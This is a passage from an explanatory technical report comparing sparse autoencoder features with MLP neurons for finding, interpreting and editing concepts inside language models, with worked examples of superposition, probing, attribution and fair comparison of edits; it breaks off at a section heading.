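# Sparse autoencoders and neuron-level methods for isolating concepts in language models

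## What are neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and what counts as isolating a concept?

Neuron-level methods and sparse autoencoders are used to find the parts of a language model that carry a particular concept, such as a country, a language or a personality trait, and to change that concept while leaving the rest of the model alone. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. A neuron-level method selects some of the model's own internal units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses the model's internal numbers as a combination of entries from a large dictionary. SAEs became popular in 2023, when single neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated concepts to be useful. In 2026 several groups returned to neurons with better tools. How the two approaches compare depends a good deal on the definitions of a neuron and of success.

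### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it carries a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as a running sum and call it the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token, and every layer then adds its output. In symbols, following Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, block i of the model computes

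r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here r is the residual stream and a is the output of the attention layer, which moves information between token positions. m is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. After the final block, the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

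The MLP layer is where the neurons are. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models use a gated version called SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a close relative. The whole layer, in the form that appears in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), is

m = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The input x is the residual stream after a rescaling step. The three W matrices contain learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so it leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

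It helps to pull this apart into single neurons, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, do. Write g_i and u_i for the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up, and w_i for the i-th column of W_down. Then

h_i = SiLU(g_i · x) × (u_i · x)

m = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + …

The number h_i is the neuron's activation. The vector w_i is fixed after training, so the neuron's entire contribution to the stream is h_i w_i, and only its size and sign vary with the text. If the gate reading g_i · x is 3 and the other reading u_i · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 w_i. If the other reading is −2 instead, the neuron subtracts 5.7 w_i. If the gate reading is −3 and the other reading is 2, the activation is only about −0.3, so the neuron has little effect. Older models have no gate and apply a simpler function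 such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their neurons can only add.

This view of the layer as a sum of small updates goes back at least to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022). The paper translated each update into the words it made more likely, and these words often expressed a recognisable concept. The same translation of the layer's total output made no sense to a human reader.

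### Three things that papers call neurons

"Neuron" has referred to at least three different sets of numbers in this literature, and Arora and colleagues separate them. MLP activations are the h_i above, measured after the nonlinearity and before W_down. MLP outputs are the entries of m, after W_down has mixed the activations. Residual-stream coordinates are the entries of r. An MLP layer typically has four times as many activations as m or r has entries, according to Elhage and colleagues.

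*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" only for an MLP hidden unit measured after the nonlinearity, and this report does the same. The definition matters because several earlier comparisons tested SAE features against MLP outputs but presented the results as conclusions about neurons.

This definition is preferable because the coordinates of the residual stream and of MLP outputs are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of coordinates a privileged basis when something in the architecture singles them out. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get a model with different coordinates and identical behaviour. There is therefore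 no reason to expect an individual coordinate to mean anything. The same is true of MLP outputs, because they are added directly to the stream.

MLP activations are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, a layer with two ReLU units maps the input (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the input by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotation changes what the layer computes, so its axes are not interchangeable with other directions. (In a gated layer, the sign of an axis is still a matter of convention, since Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both u_i and w_i leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.) A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether concepts line up with the axes, but does not guarantee that they do.

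A few residual coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated the weights of a model with 200 million parameters and found almost no change in its predictions, so the finished network did not need those specific axes. They then ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the large values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts each weight on its own scale. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small model trained with plain gradient descent does not have these unusually large coordinates. The large values therefore seem to be a by-product of training,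 and are no reason to think that residual coordinates in general represent concepts.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one concept monosemantic. In the standard example, from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a neuron in a small one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off to suppress Korean would presumably also disrupt how the model handles the other three.

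One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works if most concepts are absent most of the time, because two overlapping directions interfere only when one of their concepts is present, and a nonlinearity can filter out small interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks trained to compress 20 synthetic concepts into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. A linear network kept the five most important concepts and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at its output did the same when the concepts were common, but when they were rare it stored more than five, in overlapping directions. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a larger run with 400 concepts and 30 hidden units. As concepts became rarer, the network went from storing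 one concept per unit to storing four concepts in three units, and three in two.

The hidden units in these toy networks have no nonlinearity of their own, so they resemble residual-stream coordinates more than MLP neurons. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition there is in the MLP neurons of real models.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses. For example, two concepts can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to two neurons. The two neurons provide enough dimensions to represent the concepts without overlap, but each neuron responds to both. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally likely situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one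 situation, the model predicts that token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

What superposition does to an attempt at editing is easiest to see with three concepts in two coordinates. Place them at 120 degrees to one another:

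- concept one at (1, 0)
- concept two at (−0.5, 0.87)
- concept three at (−0.5, −0.87)

We can read how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the current vector by the concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. When only concept two is present, the vector is (−0.5, 0.87) and the reading for concept two is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The readings for concepts one and three are both −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero.

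Suppose someone tries to remove concept one by setting the first coordinate to zero. Concept one alone goes from (1, 0) to (0, 0), so it is gone. But concept two alone goes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. Concept three's reading falls by the same amount. The first coordinate was the best single unit for concept one, but it also carried a quarter of the reading for each of the other two.

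### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to recover the three directions from the two coordinates. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record a vector x at one place in the network for each token, and train the SAE to rebuild x from a few dictionary entries. That place can be the MLP activations, the MLP outputs or the residual stream. The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder:

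f_i(x) = ReLU( e_i · (x − b) + c_i )

x̂ = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + f_3(x) d_3 + …

The encoder weights e_i, the offsets b and c_i, and the directions d_i, which have length one, are all learned. A feature is one entry in this dictionary, with a fixed direction d_i and an activation f_i that changes from token to token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also call these entries "neurons", using the two terms interchangeably. The dictionary normally has many more features than the vector it describes has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors recorded from a layer of 512 neurons.

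Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ( f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + … )

where the first part measures the error of the reconstruction and the second, the sparsity term, charges for every bit of activation. The triangle shows why the charge is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so activations of (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild concept one perfectly. Reconstruction error cannot tell them apart. The sparsity term can, since their totals are 1, 2.5 and 7, and it favours the description in which only the first feature is active.

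The sparsity penalty also lowers the feature activations. With one feature active on a concept of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, a little below the true strength. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general trade-off: a larger λ leaves fewer features active but loses information, while a smaller λ reconstructs the vector more accurately but with features that are harder to interpret. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each token. Both methods reconstruct x imperfectly, and no feature represents the part of x that the dictionary misses.

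To remove a concept with an SAE, one can subtract the feature's activation times its direction, f_i d_i, from x. Suppose the SAE has found the three directions of the triangle, and its encoder takes the three readings and applies ReLU. When concept one is present alone, subtracting f_1 d_1 removes it completely. When concept two is present alone, f_1 is zero, so the same edit leaves concept two's reading at 1, which is an improvement over zeroing a coordinate.

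This depends on the concepts occurring alone. When one and two are both present, the vector is (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder's readings are 0.5 for concept one and −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 for concept two. Both are half the true strength because each direction points partly against the other. Subtracting f_1 d_1 therefore removes only half of concept one and leaves (0, 0.87), so in this case the dictionary does no better than zeroing the first coordinate, which gives the same vector.

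No choice of weights and offsets fixes this for an encoder of this form. A slower search would fix it, since the sparsest exact description of (0.5, 0.87) is one unit of concept one plus one of concept two. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder deliberately, because it can handle very large datasets and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot use. The two-dimensional example also exaggerates the problem, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can lie almost at right angles and interfere much less. Still, a person's gender and profession, or a city's country and language, very often appear in the same text, and those are the cases where people most want to separate concepts.

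### Three tests of isolation

Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number inside a network, from a concept, which is a quality that a text may or may not have and that a person can describe in words. Isolation is a claim about how a unit of the model (a neuron, a feature, or a small group of either) relates to a concept. Three tests determine whether that claim holds.

The unit should detect the concept, meaning that it is active on texts with the concept and inactive on texts without it. It can fail by missing some instances of the concept or by activating on other text. The neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests fails in the second way, no matter how reliably it detects Korean.

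Changing the unit should change the concept in what the model writes. Researchers may ablate the unit by setting it to zero or to its average value. The average is often safer, since the unit may never be zero in normal use. They may also steer the model by raising or lowering the unit's value and watching the output. Passing the detection test does not show what effect these changes will have. In 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose output vector points the same way as the direction they detect, and others, more common in later layers, whose output vector points the opposite way. Turning up a neuron of the second type will suppress the concept, even though the neuron can be excellent at detecting it.

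An edit should change nothing besides the target concept. This is the hardest test to state properly, because someone has to list what should stay the same. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the countries of other cities should not change, and neither should the model's arithmetic. But a consistent model would also move Paris to Asia, and an experimenter who scores the continent as a separate fact will count that as damage. Results on isolation always depend on what someone chose to hold fixed. Some benchmarks give separate scores for the change in the target, called cause, and the stability of everything on the list, called isolation.

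The list can cover neighbouring facts and correlated attributes, but not everything a model knows, so researchers use summary measures for general knowledge. One is next-token loss, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. It needs no labels, works on any text, and quickly reveals broad damage. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in an open Qwen model at each step, the loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call a modest effect.

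Average loss can hide severe damage to a rare topic, though. Suppose an edit ruins the model's predictions on a topic that supplies one token in a thousand, adding 5 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average rises by only 0.005, which is less than 0.2 percent for a small model with a loss of about 3 and would be easy to miss.

The other usual measure is accuracy on a benchmark such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. A benchmark tests knowledge more directly than the loss and shows which subjects the model has become worse at, but it misses any knowledge its questions don't cover. Neither measure is quite enough for steering experiments, because a model can keep its knowledge and still write badly. Peng and colleagues describe some evaluations in which another language model judges whether each answer is fluent, responds to the prompt, and contains the concept.

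A lower benchmark score also may not mean that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous material about cyberattacks. The models' accuracy on questions about this material had dropped, but most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

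## How does each method find the units that carry a concept?

Neuron-level methods and SAEs differ mainly in where their candidate units come from. Neurons are already part of the model, while researchers must train an SAE to get its features. The remaining steps are similar. Researchers score the candidates, keep a few, change them, and measure the effect on the target concept and on everything else.

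### Scoring neurons

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on texts with the concept and its average activation on texts without it. Ranking every neuron in a model this way takes little compute, but the method scores each neuron separately and can miss neurons that are informative only as a group.

Sparse probing looks for groups. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, allowed theirs to use at most k neurons. Their procedure runs roughly as follows:

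1. Label a set of texts or tokens as having the concept or not, and record the activations of one MLP layer. If the concept covers a whole passage, as a language does, average over the passage.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest contrasts, so that the search stays manageable.
3. Choose k of these. For small k, an exact search can prove that no other k of them fit better. For larger k, fit a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and refit until k remain.
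4. Fit a fresh probe to the k neurons and test it on new texts.
5. Repeat for other layers and other values of k.

The phrase "social security" shows why k may need to be greater than one. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fired on this phrase and on many unrelated ones. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

They score probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found):

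F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a neuron fires on 90 of 100 French passages and on 30 of 900 others, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.82. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of texts. If only one passage in a thousand were French, the same neuron's precision would be below 3 percent. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem with a neuron that scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

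The choice of negative examples matters just as much. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may pick out a neuron that responds to people in general, while one trained to distinguish them from other people's names may pick out a neuron that responds to anything political.

A probe shows what a neuron detects, but measuring the neuron's effect on the model requires a separate test. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron for French in a model with 70 million parameters, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent and the loss on other text was nearly unchanged. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

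Another method penalizes the total size of the probe's weights, much as the SAE loss penalizes activation, and keeps every neuron with a nonzero weight, so k doesn't have to be fixed. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* to look for neurons behind false answers. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time or never. The probe kept between four and nine of the model's 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset.

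Other neurons would have worked about as well. In follow-up checks, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron outside the selection. The probe's penalty on absolute weights helps explain this. If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on either as for 0.5 on each, so which one the probe keeps can depend on noise in the sample. A penalty on squared weights favours spreading the weight across both, and the top neurons under that penalty included at most a quarter of the original selection.

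Zeroing nine neurons chosen by a probe lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so more than half of the drop may have depended little on which neurons the probe chose.

Attribution is a more direct way to look for effects. Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured s, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The attribution of a neuron is

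A = (h − h′) × ∂s/∂h

where h and h′ are its activations on the two openings, and the gradient ∂s/∂h is the rate at which s changes with h. A neuron that goes from 1 to 3 with a gradient of 0.4 gets 0.8. A neuron that goes from 1 to 6 with a gradient of 0.01 gets 0.05, although a contrast would rank it higher. Arora and colleagues averaged these scores over 300 pairs and kept the k highest. The plain gradient describes only small changes, which is why they computed it with two refinements, integrated gradients and RelP. Without paired texts, h alone can replace the difference.

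Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without using labelled examples. They had an AI agent or a similarity search pick neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automatically generated descriptions of them, and a readout of what they contribute to the model's output.

### Changing the chosen neurons

Every edit to a neuron replaces its activation h with another value h*. This adds (h* − h) w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector. Ablation sets h* to zero or to an average. Scaling multiplies h by a constant (Cavus and colleagues used 0, 1 and 2), and clamping sets h* to the same value on every token. Shone and Dunlap steer by adding a fixed multiple of w, which is the same as raising h by a constant.

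Scaling a neuron's activation has no effect where the activation is zero, so it can strengthen a concept that is already present but can't introduce one. Clamping can introduce a concept, but it acts on every token, including those where the concept is irrelevant. Scaling also preserves the activation's sign, so doubling a negative activation pushes the model further away from w.

### Dividing a neuron into parts

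These edits treat a neuron as a single unit. If it responds to several concepts, one can try to divide it by how strongly it activates or by its weights.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, take the first route with a method called NeuronLens. What they call neurons are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, and not MLP neurons. For each coordinate, they collect its values on texts with a given concept, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assign the concept the range

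μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which covers about 98.8 percent of a normal distribution. They then zero the coordinate only when its value falls in that range.

Suppose the values for sport on some coordinate have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, giving sport a range of 3 to 5. If business has a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, an edit for sport almost never changes the values for business. If business has a mean of 3.5, about 89 percent of its values fall in the range for sport, and the edit is hardly better than always zeroing the coordinate. The method therefore depends on how well the concepts separate. Haider and colleagues report limited overlap in the coordinates that respond most strongly to a concept, and more overlap in the others.

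They edit the top 30 percent of a layer's coordinates at once in a Llama model, and the top 50 percent in GPT-2 and BERT. In the Llama model, zeroing whole coordinates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8. Zeroing them only within the range raised it to about 8. A gentler version, which adjusts the suppression to each value's distance from the concept's mean, raised it by only about half a point. Ranges also reduced the side effects of editing SAE features, so the idea is not specific to neurons.

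Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, divide MLP neurons by their weights. Their method, ROTATE, finds its directions without running the model on any text. It multiplies a weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, which gives a number z for each token in the vocabulary. If the vector has one clear meaning, a few tokens should stand far apart from the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

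K = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the vocabulary. K is 0 for a normal distribution. It is 95 if one token in a hundred scores 1 and the rest score 0, and −2 if half the tokens score 1 and half score 0.

ROTATE finds a "vocabulary channel" by turning a neuron's weight vector towards a direction with high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original. It then masks the tokens that stood out and starts again from the original vector, 50 times in all. For one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, this produced separate channels for "until" and for "negative" and "positive". Subtracting (w · v) v from a weight vector w removes a channel v of length one.

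When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a channel from a neuron's gate weights, the neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts they had assigned to that channel and barely changed on other texts. Part of this follows from the set-up, since they assigned each text to the channel it matched best. A test of the output weights avoids that problem. They had the model turn a neuron's output vector into words. Removing a channel made that channel's words 87 to 90 percent rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 percent more common.

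Both tests concern a single neuron, but other neurons may carry the same concept, so removing a channel may not remove the concept from the model's output. ROTATE also misses functions that aren't tied to particular words, such as regulating the model's confidence.

### Training, labelling and using an SAE

To use an SAE, researchers first train its dictionary, unless they can use one from a published collection such as Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, which cover some open models. The training method affects the features. For instance, Shu and colleagues describe gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a feature is active and how active it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it no longer shrinks the activations.

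Training a sparse autoencoder yields thousands of numbered features without names. Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model for a short description. The website Neuronpedia has such descriptions from GPT-4. The same procedure works for neurons.

Researchers can then test a description. Avrahamy and colleagues ask a language model to write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that don't, then check whether the unit is more active on the first group. In another test, called simulation, a model predicts the unit's activations from the description alone. Tigges and colleagues used simulation as one of four tests of neuron descriptions that AI agents had written.

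Descriptions based on the strongest activations can be badly incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases, but in a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses this by describing several meanings for one neuron and revising them against the neuron's measured activations.

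A description of when a unit is active can also miss what the unit does. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name John both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John.

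Researchers can therefore use labels to find candidate features, then choose among them with contrasts, probes or attribution. The formulas are the same as for neurons, with the feature's activation f in place of h. For attribution, the gradient with respect to f is d · g, where d is the feature's direction and g is the gradient with respect to the whole vector x. The same edits also work for features. Adding (f* − f) d to x ablates, scales or clamps a feature, depending on f*, and adding a fixed multiple of d steers the model.

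### What to do with the reconstruction error

An SAE rebuilds x only approximately, so x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error. Anyone who edits a feature has to decide whether to keep ε:

- keep the error: x + (f* − f) d
- drop the error: x̂ + (f* − f) d

Suppose x is (2, 1), its reconstruction x̂ is (1.8, 0.9), and we ablate a feature with activation 1 and direction (1, 0). The result is (1, 1) if we keep the reconstruction error x − x̂, which is (0.2, 0.1), and (0.8, 0.9) if we drop it.

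If we drop the error ε, the model behaves differently even before any edit. We then need two baselines, the original model and the model running on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, to separate the damage done by the edit from that done by the SAE. If we keep the error, an unedited model behaves normally, but any trace of the concept in ε survives the edit. When an ablation fails, it may then be hard to tell whether we chose the wrong feature or the error carried the concept. Keeping the error seems the better default for studies of editing, because then only the intended edit changes the model.

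Arora and colleagues treat the SAE's reconstruction error as one more unit and keep it if its attribution is high enough. Counting it as one unit favors the SAE, because the error is a whole vector rather than a single number. Neurons leave no such error, because their contributions add up exactly to the layer's output.

### Data, compute and labels

The table compares the methods, with the number of candidates for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

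| Method | Data and labels | Computation | Candidates | For a new model or layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast or attribution on neurons | Contrasting texts for each concept | Forward passes, plus gradients for attribution | 14,336 neurons | Run the texts again |
| Sparse probing | Labelled texts for each concept | A small classifier | 14,336 neurons | Refit the probe; the labels can often stay |
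| NeuronLens | Labelled texts for each concept | Means and standard deviations | 4,096 coordinates | Recompute the ranges |
| ROTATE | None to find channels; text to describe them | Hours on one GPU | 50 channels for each weight vector | Run it again |
| SAE | A very large unlabelled corpus; some labels to choose features | Training a second network | 32,768 features in the Llama Scope version | Train and label again, unless someone has published one |

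Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE takes 6.7 GPU-hours for a layer of this model. They also report that extracting one channel from each of 5,000 neurons takes 11 minutes, which would imply about 26 hours for the layer at 50 channels per neuron, so the actual compute time is uncertain. Either way, it doesn't grow with dataset size.

Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, but one dictionary can serve for many concepts, which is useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. For a single known concept, it takes much less computation to search the existing neurons using a few hundred labelled examples. The difference grows when the model is still being trained, because following its changes with learned features takes additional computation, as Arora and colleagues note.

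A larger pool of candidates has a drawback, since more of them will match the labels by chance. With 15 labelled texts, a unit that has a 50% chance of firing on each text has a 1 in 32,768 chance of matching every label. If all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B fired this way, we would expect about 11 to match. Real activations aren't this random, but chance matches are a problem for both neurons and features, and the remedy is to test the selected units on new texts.

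### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should be applied at the same place in the model, and matching the layer number is not enough. The residual stream after layer 12 contains the output of every earlier layer, while the neurons of layer 12 contribute only to what that layer adds. An SAE trained on the residual stream may therefore find a concept that those neurons played no part in computing. An SAE trained on the same MLP layer is more comparable to the neurons.

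Features and neurons should also be selected by the same rule. If a researcher picks features by attribution scores and neurons by contrast scores, any difference in the results may reflect the scores more than the units. Arora and colleagues avoid this by using the same 300 training pairs, attribution rule and 40 test pairs for both, and they compare neurons and features across a range of set sizes. Comparing equal numbers of units matters because a larger set is more likely both to capture the concept and to disturb something else.

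The condition that is easiest to overlook is equal strength. Applying the same multiplier to a neuron and a feature doesn't achieve it, because doubling an activation of 20 is a much bigger push than doubling one of 0.5, if their directions have similar lengths. What has to match is the effect on the target. Here is an invented example, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Edit | Target concept | Other concepts |
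|---|---|---|
| Feature, ablated | 40 | 8 |
| Neurons, ablated | 80 | 20 |
| Neurons, partly suppressed | 40 | 4 |

When the neuron edit is weakened until it has the same effect on the target as the feature edit, it does half as much damage to other concepts. The feature appears more selective in the first two rows, where it does less damage and has the better ratio of intended effect to side effects, 5 to 1 against 4 to 1, but the neuron edit there is stronger. Ratios don't correct for strength, because side effects can grow faster than the intended effect as an edit gets stronger. The best practice is to try several strengths and compare side effects where both methods have the same effect on the target.

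One result from Haider and colleagues happens to meet this condition. They tried to make a Llama model unable to recognise one news topic at a time. Zeroing whole coordinates cut accuracy on the target topic by 93.4 points, and zeroing them only within the concept's range cut it by 93.5. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66.0 points with the first edit and by 48.4 with the second. The range-based edit was clearly more selective at equal strength, but with a 48-point drop on the other topics, it was still far from isolating a single topic.

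## Are neurons harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features?

Changing one concept requires knowing what each candidate unit represents. Researchers turned from neurons to SAEs in 2023 largely because SAE features were easier for people and language models to describe. A description can cover what makes a unit fire or what the unit contributes to the output when it fires. Most of the 2023 evidence is about what makes units fire, while much of the 2026 evidence in favour of neurons is about what they contribute to the output, so the two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest.

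### The ratings that turned the field to SAEs

The first large test covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron and asked it for a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

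Only about 1.7 percent of the neurons scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most, and 0.2 percent did on random passages alone. At a score of 0.7, the guesses account for roughly half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49). A neuron may score low because it has no simple description, because GPT-4 wrote a bad one, or because GPT-4 simulated a good one badly. Nick Cammarata, who started this project at OpenAI, cites the 1.7 percent figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which reaches the opposite conclusion about neurons.

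In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on SAE features, mainly using a model with 70 million parameters. The features scored higher than random directions, directions from two standard statistical methods, and the model's own coordinates. However, the SAEs in the headline comparison were trained on the residual stream, so the coordinates were also from the residual stream. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful, and the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

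Bricken and colleagues rated neurons drawn from the 512 MLP neurons in their one-layer model. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored neurons and features from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. He gave higher scores when he could confidently describe something specific that fitted both the unit's activations and the tokens it made more likely. Many neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest examples are shown, so the team divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

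Features also did better than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, Claude wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activation on 540 tokens. The predictions were significantly better for features. In the second, Claude used the description to judge whether a unit made a given token more likely. Half of the tokens were ones that the unit strongly promoted and half were random, so guessing would score 50 percent. Claude scored 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons. Because the descriptions covered when a unit fires, the second test measures how well a unit's effect on the output can be predicted from what activates it. A neuron with a clear effect would score badly if that effect had little to do with what activates it.

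An example from the same model shows the difficulty the raters faced with neurons. The SAE had a feature for Arabic script, but the neuron whose activations followed it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic made up only a small fraction of its activity. Only one neuron in the model had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and just one of those 20 was Arabic. Someone who looked only at neurons would hardly have noticed that the model treated Arabic separately.

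The result also held in a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The comparison was not quite like for like, because the SAE took the whole residual stream as input, while the researchers compared its features' specificity only with that of neurons in the preceding layer.

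A difference in training also affects all these comparisons. The sparsity term keeps a feature at zero on most text, so it has few weak activations to explain. Ordinary language-model training has no such term, so a rater who looks at a neuron's whole activation range will see many weak activations that fit no description. The ratings do not show whether those activations affect the model's output.

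### Better descriptions, and two signs

Some of the poor scores were due to poor descriptions, not to the neurons themselves. In 2024 the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to propose several descriptions of each neuron and another to simulate the neuron from each description. They kept the description whose simulation best matched the neuron's actual activations, and reported that these descriptions were about as good as those written by human experts.

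They also described a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. This matters in gated models, where a neuron adds its output vector on some texts and subtracts it on others. The two sets of texts can be quite different, so a rater who pools them may miss that each has a clear pattern.

The neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name John is easy to misinterpret from the texts with its highest positive activations. According to Shone and Dunlap, its gate is open (g · x is well above zero) only when its activation is negative, so it promotes John by adding −w. Its positive activations are small because they occur only when the gate is nearly shut. Collecting the texts with the highest positive activations would therefore capture only this leakage and miss the texts where the neuron promotes John.

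Transluce's descriptions still answered only the question of what makes a neuron fire, and not what it contributes.

### One main job

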